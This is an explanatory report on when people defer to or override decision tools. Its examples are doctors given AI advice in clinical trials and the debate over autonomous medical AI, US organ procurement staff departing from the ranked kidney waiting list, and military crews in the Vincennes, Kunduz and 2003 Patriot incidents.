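Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have replied that this is the ordinary effect of bad information. Doctors would presumably also do worse with a false laboratory report, and nobody would call that a bias towards laboratories. To show that doctors defer to AI more than to other sources, a trial would have to give other doctors the same false advice from a colleague or a textbook, much as Kahn and colleagues compared an AI's advice with a human analyst's. The Pakistani trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether half-wrong advice was worse than none. Whatever the effect is called, it is a danger in any hospital that relies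 on doctors to catch a model's errors.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would correct a tool after seeing evidence against it. They ran two experiments with a total of 223 people, recruited online, who said they were doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

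The labels meant nothing. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whichever label they had. The drug's true effect was the difference between the two rates:

P(recovery if treated) − P(recovery if untreated) = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5

The doctors treated 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of the others. Of 30 patients with the unfavourable label, about ten more went without the drug than in the other group, and about five of those ten would have recovered only with it. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 68 for patients with the favourable label and 47 for the rest.

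Doctors who follow a label can miss the evidence against it. A doctor who treats 89% of a group of 30 sees only about three untreated patients, too few to show how many people would have recovered without treatment. A hospital that gives a treatment to nearly everyone an algorithm selects can have the same problem.

The experiment was artificial and made trusting the tool fairly reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the patients except the label, and could not use their medical knowledge because the disease was fictional. The researchers had already found the same pattern among members of the public, in a version that did not describe the labels as AI-generated. This supports the view that people trust classifications in general, and that AI labels may not be special in this respect.

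In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, the same participants who rejected too much good advice in the first round accepted too much bad advice later, as the researchers reduced the AI's accuracy to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. In the last round, when every recommendation was wrong, they were right only 58% of the time. That was below the unaided accuracy of the participants who recorded an answer before seeing the advice. Only six of the 48 later reported, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

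Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not protect participants. In the last round, those who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the AI, perhaps because the researchers had told everyone that it was 96% accurate. Explicit warnings may help more. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which tested 175 students playing clinicians, those told that the AI could be wrong took on less of its bias. But the doctors in Pakistan had received much more preparation than a warning, and the planted errors still misled them.

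### The 2026 argument against supervision

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the medical journal JAMA. They argue that AI already equals or beats doctors at taking a history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect that as AI improves further, doctors who supervise it will make care worse. They predict that AI will be ready to do some of these tasks alone by 2030.

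An essay in Medical Economics describes two studies comparing AI with doctors. In one, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In the other, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, though the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The essay also blames doctors' algorithm aversion and the loss of skill that may follow when they rely on AI, citing a study of endoscopists who had become used to AI assistance.

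The argument is essentially the inequality above. In an interview for Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel gave the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, which would make ten mistakes in 10,000 cases. A doctor who caught all ten but wrongly changed one in 500 of the correct answers would add about 20 new mistakes.

That reasoning is sound, but it depends on an accuracy that nobody has shown in ordinary care. On the complex cases in the essay's own evidence, o3 was right 60% of the time. To improve on that, a doctor would need to correct wrong answers at only slightly more than 1.5 times the rate at which they changed right answers to wrong ones. Doctors might not manage that, because those who found few of the diagnoses themselves may not recognise many of the AI's errors. The inequality also counts every mistake equally. A doctor who makes twenty right answers wrong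 without harming anyone, but stops one fatal prescription, lowers accuracy and still does more good than harm.

Several critics object to the reliance on simulated cases. Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim unproven because the studies did not test real-world medicine. Before a model reads a written case, someone has questioned the patient, noticed what mattered and removed contradictions. In a clinic, the doctor's most useful override may be to point out that the record is wrong. A commenter on Vinay Prasad's response to the essay argues that doctors add little in such studies because the researchers have left them no facts to correct. Emanuel and his co-authors accept that most of their evidence is simulated, and say that rules on liability, regulation and payment make real tests difficult.

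The objection is weaker when a model works from real patient data. But Adam Rodman, who worked on both GPT-4 trials, said of one such test in emergency medicine that better diagnosis does not mean deploying the model improves care. Narang (2026) reports that the important decision in an emergency department is often how urgently someone needs treatment and where to send them.

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes how, over decades of improvement efforts, hospitals often adopted measures of good practice that were easy to record, such as following a guideline, and then found that patients did no better. Studies of AI mostly use measures of this kind.

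The American Medical Association replied that diagnosis is only part of medicine. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether people with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them. His question partly misses the point of the essay, which concerns specific cognitive tasks and accepts that surgery and childbirth still need people. But the association makes a better point in its new framework, that treatment should reflect a patient's circumstances and goals. If an AI recommends chemotherapy and the patient would rather have a few good months at home, a doctor who follows the patient's wishes may score badly against a guideline without having made a mistake. There is little research on such cases. Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* and found them concentrated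 on interpreting diagnostic information, with fewer on choosing treatment.

Critics also raised the co-authors' financial interests. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual clinic company run by his son and co-author, Neal Khosla. Prasad answered that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that the journal could publish a reply by someone with no such interest. He also thought it entirely possible that doctors who override AI make outcomes worse. The co-authors' interests are a good reason to check which studies they chose, but the two large reviews that support their main argument are independent of them.

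### What happened to patients in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial that measured what happens to patients when clinicians can accept or ignore a language model's advice. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use electronic records with or without GPT-4o. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and do much of the work of doctors. In the group with GPT-4o, the model checked the officers' notes in the background and issued a red alert when it classified something as wrong or harmful.

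Some alerts helped. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child who turned out to need a specialist and possibly surgery. An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians who used it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

In the randomised trial, experts again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans better, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of its patients and 2.0% of those in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%. The range around that estimate ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the tool may have helped modestly or not at all.

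Clinicians' reactions to the alerts may be one reason. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of those cases, the clinician must have followed some or all of the advice, so counting only complete refusals would miss most of the unjustified responses. In many of these cases, the clinician changed something but did not do everything the alert called for.

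This is stronger evidence than the first GPT-4 trial that clinicians neglect good advice, because they received the advice without asking for it. It does not show that patients would have been healthier if clinicians had followed all of the advice. The clinicians had met the patients and may have known things that were not in the notes. Many common illnesses also get better regardless of treatment.

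The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it could not test the JAMA essay's main claim. A trial that could test it would need to compare three arrangements for similar patients: clinicians alone, clinicians who can override the AI, and the AI without a clinician's veto. It would have to measure deaths, complications, failed treatment and patients' views of their care. It would also have to start with the patient's own account, so that the AI did not benefit from a doctor having already organized the case.

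Such a trial would have to be large. If treatment fails for 2.0% of patients under one arrangement and 1.5% under another, researchers would need about 11,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each clinician treats many of them. The Kenyan trial had fewer than 5,000 in each group. Researchers would need fewer patients if they studied sicker people, but letting an AI make the final decision is harder to justify when a mistake could kill someone.

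Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with the help of a voice-based AI. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while patients receiving standard care, whose doctors adjusted the dose, took more than 56. The AI could adjust doses without waiting for an appointment, so its advantage may have come more from speed than from judgment. The trial does not show what would have happened if doctors had reviewed each of the AI's changes and rejected some.

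## Organ transplants given outside the ranked waiting list

Medical staff also override tools much simpler than diagnostic AI. When someone in the United States dies and leaves organs fit for transplant, a computer uses a fixed formula, not machine learning, to rank the patients who could receive each one. This report includes the ranking because staff now often depart from it in real care, and each time they do, identifiable patients lose an offer the rules had reserved for them.

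### How the list works and how staff leave it

About 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney. According to *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026), the list for each kidney ranks patients mainly by how long they have waited. It also gives priority to children, to people whose antibodies would attack most donated kidneys, and to patients near the donor. One of about 55 nonprofit organ procurement organisations offers the kidney to the first patient's hospital. If the hospital refuses, the organisation moves to the next patient.

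In an out-of-sequence allocation, the organisation stops following the ranked list before anyone has accepted the kidney. It usually makes an "open offer" to a hospital it expects to accept, and that hospital may give the kidney to any of its patients. The hospitals that the organisation skipped never learn that a kidney was available. This kind of override helps one patient at another's expense, so it is neither harsher nor more lenient than the tool's advice.

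In April 2024 a kidney in exceptional condition became available in Texas, and 15-year-old Marcus Edsall-Parr was first on the regular list. He had waited nearly ten years, and his antibodies ruled out almost every donor. A hospital in Illinois had a prior claim for a patient who needed several organs, but that operation fell through. The Texas organisation, LifeGift, should then have offered the kidney to Marcus, whose doctor had already asked for it and volunteered to collect it. Instead it gave the Illinois hospital an open offer. The kidney went to a man 3,557 places further down the list who had waited less than six months.

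The New York Times reported this case in a February 2025 investigation, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025). LifeGift's chief executive said the organisation had acted in good faith to place the kidney. But the kidney had been outside the donor's body for only ten hours, and a pump can preserve one for up to 48. It would very probably have gone to Marcus if LifeGift had followed the list. He later received a less compatible kidney and still needed dialysis two days a week. Most cases are harder to judge, because nobody asked the skipped patients' doctors whether they wanted the organ.

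### The rise from 2020 to 2024

Yu and colleagues identified out-of-sequence kidneys from the codes and notes that staff enter when they skip a patient. Adding up their categories gives these totals:

| Year | Kidneys transplanted out of sequence | Median place where skipping began, if both of a donor's kidneys went out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 496 |
| 2021 | 789 | 159 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 59 |
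| 2023 | 3,489 | 34 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 29 |

In 2024, 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors were given outside the ranked waiting list. The share also rose for other organs. *AOOS Workgroup Update* (Wilkerson, 2025) reports that out-of-sequence allocations rose from about 1% of all organ allocations in 2019 to 18% in 2024.

Two policy changes probably contributed. In 2020, federal regulators decided to grade procurement organisations and, starting in 2026, dismiss the worst performers, which put pressure on all the organisations to place more organs. In 2021, a new kidney policy enlarged the area that counts as local, so placing each kidney involved more hospitals and more offers.

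Some organisations also made an emergency measure routine. Mid-America Transplant, in St. Louis, required open offers once a kidney had been outside the body for 12 hours, then cut the limit to eight and later six. Its leaders said rules requiring offers to patients nationwide had left them less time. But a former head of South Florida's organisation told the Times that open offers also saved money. Hospitals pay a set fee for each organ, and faster placement lowers staff costs.

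*Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* (Liyanage, Akizhanov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of out-of-sequence kidney allocation ranged from 0% to 43% across organisations in 2022 and 2023. Differences in the kidneys are unlikely to explain such a wide range, so local habits probably mattered a great deal.

### Who lost and who gained

Staff usually offered kidneys to the patients at the top of the list first. According to Liyanage and colleagues, a third of out-of-sequence kidneys had been refused at least 100 times before staff began skipping patients, and only 4.5% had not been refused at all. Skipping the first patient, as LifeGift did, was therefore uncommon for kidneys. But by 2024 staff typically began skipping around the 29th place, and the recipient was often hundreds of places lower.

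The Times found that, across all organs, more than 1,200 people died during a five-year period after getting close to the top of a waiting list and being skipped. One was Corey Field, a grocer in Minnesota who was tenth in line for a liver and died two months later. The total may include deaths that skipping didn't cause, since some of these patients' doctors would have refused the organ.

The best evidence on who gained comes from 4,313 donors who each had one kidney placed in order and the other out of sequence. Yu and colleagues compared the two groups of recipients:

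| Recipients | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Female | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for those who had started it | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Median place on the list | 9 | 462 |

Part of this difference arises because the formula favours people who have waited longest, so almost any departure from it will help people who have waited less. Staff could produce the racial gap without considering race, but that would not reduce the harm to patients who lose their turn.

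Studies disagree about women and white patients. Liyanage and colleagues compared recipients with the patients skipped for the same kidney and found that recipients were more likely to be women. A summary of research from the CU Anschutz medical campus in Colorado describes recipients as more often male and of a race other than white. The advantage for Asian patients appears in both Yu's study and Liyanage's, so it is better supported than the results for white patients or women.

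Some hospitals also benefited more than others. Liyanage and colleagues found that out-of-sequence kidneys went disproportionately to hospitals that did more transplants and had larger shares of white and better-educated patients on their waiting lists. In northeast Ohio, Lifebanc sent 207 of its 362 out-of-sequence organs to the Cleveland Clinic, according to Axios' *Northeast Ohio nonprofit gave organs out of order, NYT reports* (2025). Former employees linked this to senior leaders whom Lifebanc had hired from the clinic. Lifebanc said it chose hospitals likely to accept, but nearby University Hospitals accepted organs at a higher rate than the clinic.

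At least 16 hospitals kept "hot lists" of patients to call when an open offer came. Some reasons for listing a patient were medical or practical, such as the patient's willingness to accept a lower-quality organ. But hospitals also have an incentive to choose healthier patients, because regulators and insurers judge them by how many survive the first year. About 80% of donated hearts went to patients sick enough to be in hospital, compared with less than 40% of hearts given out of sequence.

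### Whether skipping saves organs

Procurement organisations defend out-of-sequence offers on the grounds that a kidney deteriorates while one hospital after another refuses it. Their association, AOPO, calls these offers "rescue pathways" and blames federal policies that give organisations and hospitals conflicting incentives. If the choice is between skipping 400 people and throwing the kidney away, skipping them is clearly better, because none of them would have received it anyway and the recipient may come off dialysis.

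Staff also have information that the formula ignores. Bioethics Today's *Out of Sequence Offers* gives the example of a young donor's kidney with a poor biopsy result. The computer still offers it first to young patients who have priority for excellent kidneys, and their surgeons may well refuse it. Refusals are also informative. In *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which donors' kidneys would go unused. A model given data on early refusals did slightly better than one given biopsy results but no refusal data.

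Their model is the best support for the defence. The average predicted risk that kidneys would go unused was 22% for donors whose kidneys were all placed in order, 40% for donors with a kidney placed out of sequence, and 72% for donors whose kidneys nobody used. Staff were therefore generally skipping the list for kidneys that were harder to place. The 40% does not measure the chance that these kidneys would have gone to waste if staff had followed the list, and may understate it, because the model was trained on records that counted any kidney rescued by skipping the list as used.

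*Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* found that 41% of the kidneys placed out of sequence from 2020 to 2023 were in the better half on the standard quality index. The index doesn't include damage or biopsy results, so some of these kidneys may still have been hard to place.

The paired kidneys are a tougher test, because both came from the same donor and a hospital had already accepted one through the normal process. If staff were only trying to avoid waste, the obvious next step would be to offer that hospital the second kidney, but only 14% of the second kidneys went there. The kidneys placed out of sequence travelled further and spent a median of 24 hours in cold storage, compared with 19 for the others. Neither these kidneys nor their recipients survived significantly longer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the second kidney might have been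 damaged, or that the first hospital might not have wanted to take the same risk twice. Those explanations may account for some of the 4,313 cases, but they would have to account for a great many to show that staff were only trying to avoid waste.

National figures don't show that discards fell as skipping increased. *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* (Lentine, Smith and colleagues) reports that 29.3% of recovered kidneys were not transplanted in 2024, a higher share than before, in the year when skipping peaked. Skipping may still have prevented some discards. Organisations were recovering more kidneys from older and sicker donors, and the share might have risen further without open offers.

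Skipping then became less common, which allows a comparison in the other direction. He, Thomas and Reed (2026), in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, compared the year to October 2024 with the year after:

| | November 2023 to October 2024 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney transplants out of sequence | 20.2% | 16.8% |
| Kidneys recovered | 29,937 | 28,746 |
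| Kidneys transplanted | 20,854 | 20,699 |
| Share of recovered kidneys transplanted | 69.7% | 72.0% |

The share of kidneys used rose as skipping fell, which appears to weaken the defence that skipping prevents waste. But surgeons transplanted 155 fewer kidneys, so the share rose because fewer kidneys were recovered. A change to the quality index took effect at the same time, and Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) describes a fall in donations as the transplant system came under investigation. Skipping fell for good and middling kidneys but stayed at about 30% for the lowest-quality group, so organisations seem to have cut back where the argument from waste was weakest.

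### What the reason codes reveal

Staff are supposed to enter a code on the list for each patient they skip. Code 861 stands for an operational reason at the procurement organisation, 862 for a medical emergency in the donor, and 863 and 887 for an attempt to place the organ quickly. Code 799 means "other" and comes with a free-text note.

These entries show investigators where skipping began, how many hospitals had already received an offer, and how far down the list the recipient was. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) now combines them with other records in a monthly report on each organisation. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* also includes the quality of the kidneys and the share of out-of-sequence organs that went to each hospital, so a pattern like Lifebanc's would be easy to spot.

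The codes are much less informative about why staff skipped someone. In the data that Yu and colleagues used, about 13.8 million of 15.1 million entries had code 863, which records the method but not the reason. Workers at several organisations told the Times that they always gave "time constraints" as the reason, even when it was false. Others phoned doctors directly and left no details in the central system.

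Some staff used the "other" code for ordinary out-of-sequence offers, so counts based only on the specific codes missed them. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* found 430 such transplants in 2023, or 12% of the total, and five organisations accounted for two-thirds of them.

The most serious gap concerns failed attempts. To know whether skipping saves kidneys, one would need to estimate

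P(used if staff skip) − P(used if staff follow the list)

The second term is a counterfactual. The first should be a simple count, but Guan and colleagues point out that the data identify an out-of-sequence attempt only if someone eventually transplanted the kidney. If staff make 100 open offers and 60 succeed, the database contains 60 attempts and 60 successes. This resembles the selective labels problem in bail decisions, except that here better record-keeping could supply many of the missing outcomes. Including failed attempts would lower the success rate of skipping, but it would also show that staff had been working with kidneys that were even harder to place than the data suggest.

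### The federal response and the current rules

For years, a volunteer committee of transplant doctors and procurement officials reviewed cases in which patients were skipped and closed more than 99.5% of them without action. HRSA began asking questions in August 2024. In February 2025, after the Times sent it a summary of its findings, HRSA (2025) ordered the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that sets allocation policy, to produce a plan to fix the problem.

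An August 2025 OPTN notice, published in The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025), defines allocation out of sequence as a departure from the list that is inconsistent with the network's policy. Staff must follow the list unless a rule allows an exception. Federal regulations contain a "wastage provision" for organs that would otherwise go unused, and the compliance plan from OPTN (2025) was meant to make members comply with it. Organisations must report the outcome of each offer, including the codes for skipped patients, within 30 days. The government also opened a public dashboard in August 2025, which showed that the rate of out-of-sequence allocation for all organs was 15.2% that June, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*.

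Writing a rule for lawfully fast-tracking kidneys at risk has been harder. One proposal depended on how long a kidney had been in cold storage. A committee summary from OPTN (2025) records the objection that nobody could audit such a rule, because the system could not establish how long an organ had been cold when staff first offered it out of sequence.

OPTN (2026) reports in the minutes of its April 2026 board meeting that skipping had declined since 2025. A working group had written a standard definition of an offer that requires an electronic record, whether or not the organ is transplanted. This would fill much of the gap in the records left by failed attempts. The fast route for kidneys was still in development. According to OPTN (2026), one option the board had discussed in January is to let several hospitals consider a hard-to-place kidney at the same time and give it to the highest-ranked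 patient whose hospital accepts. That would provide much of the speed of an open offer without letting staff choose who gets the kidney.

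## The Vincennes and Kunduz attacks, where crews went against correct data

Transplant staff usually have hours to decide whether to leave the ranked list, but military crews may have only minutes, and a mistake can kill hundreds of people. American crews acted against correct data from their equipment when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and destroyed an Afghan hospital in 2015. In both cases, people kept to an early judgment after the evidence against it had become available. These were overrides only in a loose sense, because the equipment had not recommended that either crew hold fire.

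### What the Vincennes recorded and what its crew reported

On July 3, 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's combat system, Aegis, had stored its radar and transponder data on tape, so the investigators could compare the data with what the crew said and remembered:

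| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as a standing order required for all flights from Iran |
| 10:20 | 34 miles away at about 6,200 feet | Reported a military transponder code and an approaching F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 29 miles away at 7,000 feet | Told the regional commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
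| 10:22 | 20 miles away, climbing through about 10,000 feet | Captain held fire |
| 10:23 | 14 miles away at 12,000 feet | Began reporting that it was descending |
| 10:24:05 | Between 12 and 10 miles away, above 12,000 feet and climbing | Captain turned the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles away at 13,500 feet | First missile hit |

Kahn and colleagues describe the Aegis combat system as having identified the aircraft as civilian, but the inquiry supports only the narrower claim that the system's data were consistent with an airliner. Aegis had recorded a steady climb and one transponder code, of a type called Mode III, which airliners use but Iranian military aircraft sometimes used too. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry's report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

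The mistaken F-14 report probably began with a real signal. One operator had a separate transponder display that picked up replies from a fixed distance and did not follow an aircraft. He had pointed it at Bandar Abbas when the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that morning, so the display could have picked up a military code from an aircraft still on the ground. The crew knew that Iranian F-14s used that code. Aegis never linked the code to the airliner, but most people in the control room now believed they were tracking a fighter.

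The altitude reports were accurate until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who was relaying its range and altitude to the others, began to report that it was descending, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. The investigators, advised by a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, concluded that he had probably distorted the data without realising it, to fit what he already believed. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

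The investigators also considered simpler explanations. The coordinator might have confused range with altitude, or he might have read out only the range and been misheard as giving the altitude. An approaching aircraft's range keeps falling, so someone who heard "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet would have thought it was diving. Expectation may still have mattered, since a listener who was sure of an attack had less reason to question the numbers.

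The Pentagon's first public account included the false descent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe announced that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its usual air corridor. The plane had actually been climbing inside the corridor.

### How the captain decided, and whether the data would have stopped him

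Captain Will Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and equipment to the floor. The large screens in front of him could not display altitude. He relied on an air-defence adviser, who could have checked altitude on a smaller screen at his own position but did not. The adviser later said, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

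Rogers showed some restraint. He had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. An officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. But the aircraft kept approaching and did not answer the ship's warnings. Its pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the emergency channel, and the warnings did not make clear which plane they were meant for. Rogers also thought his defensive missiles would become less effective once the aircraft was within ten miles. He fired less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

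The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that altitude would have settled the question, because even at 13,000 feet the aircraft could have attacked within the remaining nine miles.

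Events on the Sides, an American frigate about 18 miles away, give some support to Fogarty and Crist. Its captain saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, and two of his crew took it for a commercial flight. But he had an easier decision than Rogers, because the airliner was not flying towards his ship and he was not in a gunfight. Even so, an accurate altitude report would probably have made Rogers hesitate again.

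### Criticisms of the Fogarty report

The inquiry found no negligence by anyone in the Navy and gave Iran part of the blame. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* notes that one officer was faulted for not checking what he told the captain, but critics considered the findings far too lenient. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, wrote in 1989 that the Vincennes had seemed too aggressive even before that day. In 1992, Newsweek and ABC News reported that it had been in Iranian waters when it fired, and accused the Navy of hiding this. The declassified text of the inquiry confirms that the ship entered Iranian waters during the gunfight. This weakens the claim that the crew was only defending itself, though it does not affect the altitude data.

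Other critics objected to blaming the crew instead of the machine. Time's *blaming men not machines* summarised the findings that way when they leaked. The inquiry praised Aegis for working as designed, but the design kept altitude off the captain's screen and let an operator see one aircraft's code while tracking another. Fogarty recommended looking into changes to both features, in effect accepting that the equipment had made the crew's mistake easier.

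Another possible cause was the way ships shared track numbers. Aegis first assigned the airliner track number 4474, then changed it to 4131. A British ship's data link later assigned 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have seen the wrong plane's details, and one operator on the Vincennes briefly did so. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew remembered the airliner flying at about 445, although its real speed was about 380. The investigators concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred, so the similar speeds may be a coincidence.

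The evidence for scenario fulfillment is also limited. The medical experts arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and the tapes did not record what Rogers and his adviser had displayed on their consoles. The tapes prove that the altitude reports were wrong, but the explanation for the error is an inference.

### Kunduz: a sensible doubt and a mistaken replacement

In October 2015, American special forces were helping Afghan troops retake the city of Kunduz from the Taliban. The Afghans asked for air support near a former intelligence building that they believed the Taliban held. The American commander sent the building's correct coordinates to an AC-130 gunship, a plane that circles its target and fires from its side.

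Hlad (2015), in *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack*, reports the errors that General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, later described. The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early, without a normal briefing or a list of places it must not attack. Its electronic messaging equipment then failed. Near Kunduz the crew thought someone had fired a missile at them, so they left their usual orbit, which made some of the targeting systems less accurate. When they entered the target's coordinates, their sensors pointed to an open field about 300 metres away from it.

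At more than eight miles from the target, small errors matter a great deal. If a sensor is off by a small angle θ, measured in radians, and the target is at distance d, the aim shifts by roughly

error = d × θ

At 13 kilometres, an angle of only 1.3 degrees (0.023 radians) would shift it by 300 metres.

The crew were right to reject the field, since an empty field could not be the building they had been sent to attack. Their mistake was to replace it with the nearest large building that fitted the verbal description, which was the trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders).

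The crew then doubted their choice for a long time. *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (Sisk, 2016) reports that they asked the special forces' air controller whether the large complex was the target, and heard 15 seconds later that it was. They watched nine people walking around without weapons and asked again. The controller replied that the Taliban held the compound and that the people were hostile. The crew asked once more whether he meant the T-shaped building, and the controller, who could not see it from where he was, cleared them to fire.

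When the gunship returned to its normal orbit, the same coordinates correctly pointed to the intelligence building. The crew's reason for distrusting the system was gone, but as Campbell put it, they "remained fixated on the physical description". US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* describes the crew turning their weapons back to the hospital after exchanges with the ground team. They rejected the correct location because of a judgment they had made earlier, when the system was faulty and they rejected the wrong location it gave.

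### The missed checks and MSF's objections

MSF had given the hospital's coordinates to American officials, and the military had entered them correctly on its no-strike list of protected sites. The crew could not readily access this list. A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram Airfield. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report on Afghan hospital attack ‘shocking,’ medical group says*, headquarters did not realise that the coordinates were on the list. Checks that should have protected civilians also failed before the 2026 strike on Minab, in Iran.

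Central Command noted that the hospital had no symbol, such as a red cross, that the crew could easily see at night. But Jeong (2017), in *Searching for Ground Truth in the Kunduz Hospital Bombing*, describes it as one of the few buildings with a generator, lit up in a dark city. The crew could not have identified it as a hospital from the lights alone, but a lit building was an odd choice for a Taliban hiding place.

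The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. and kept firing for half an hour. MSF began calling American officials at about 2:19, but the ground commander did not realise what was happening until the attack was ending or already over. The official investigation counted at least 30 deaths, and MSF later raised the figure to 42, including 14 of its staff.

The military disciplined 16 people, mostly with reprimands, suspensions and retraining. It concluded that some had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because they had not known the building was a hospital. Doctors Without Borders (2016) replied that even an unintentional attack can be a grave breach of the law. It said that the punishments were disproportionately light and that it could not understand why nobody had called off the attack. It also asked for an independent inquiry, which it had not received when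 the military published its findings.

MSF demanded an independent inquiry, but the military investigated itself and published a redacted report, so outsiders could not fully test its claim that the crew had become fixated. Both sides agree, however, that the hospital contained no armed fighters, that the crew had doubts, and that the correct coordinates were available before they fired.

### The Patriot missiles that hit allied aircraft

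The crews might not have attacked Flight 655 and the Kunduz hospital if they had followed a rule of always trusting the machine. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators' habit of trusting the machine led to the deaths of three allied airmen.

On March 23, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning to base. Its computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both men on board. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, and thought that the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed. The battery also had no working link to its headquarters, which might have corrected the mistake. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed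 its pilot after the system misclassified the plane as a ballistic missile.

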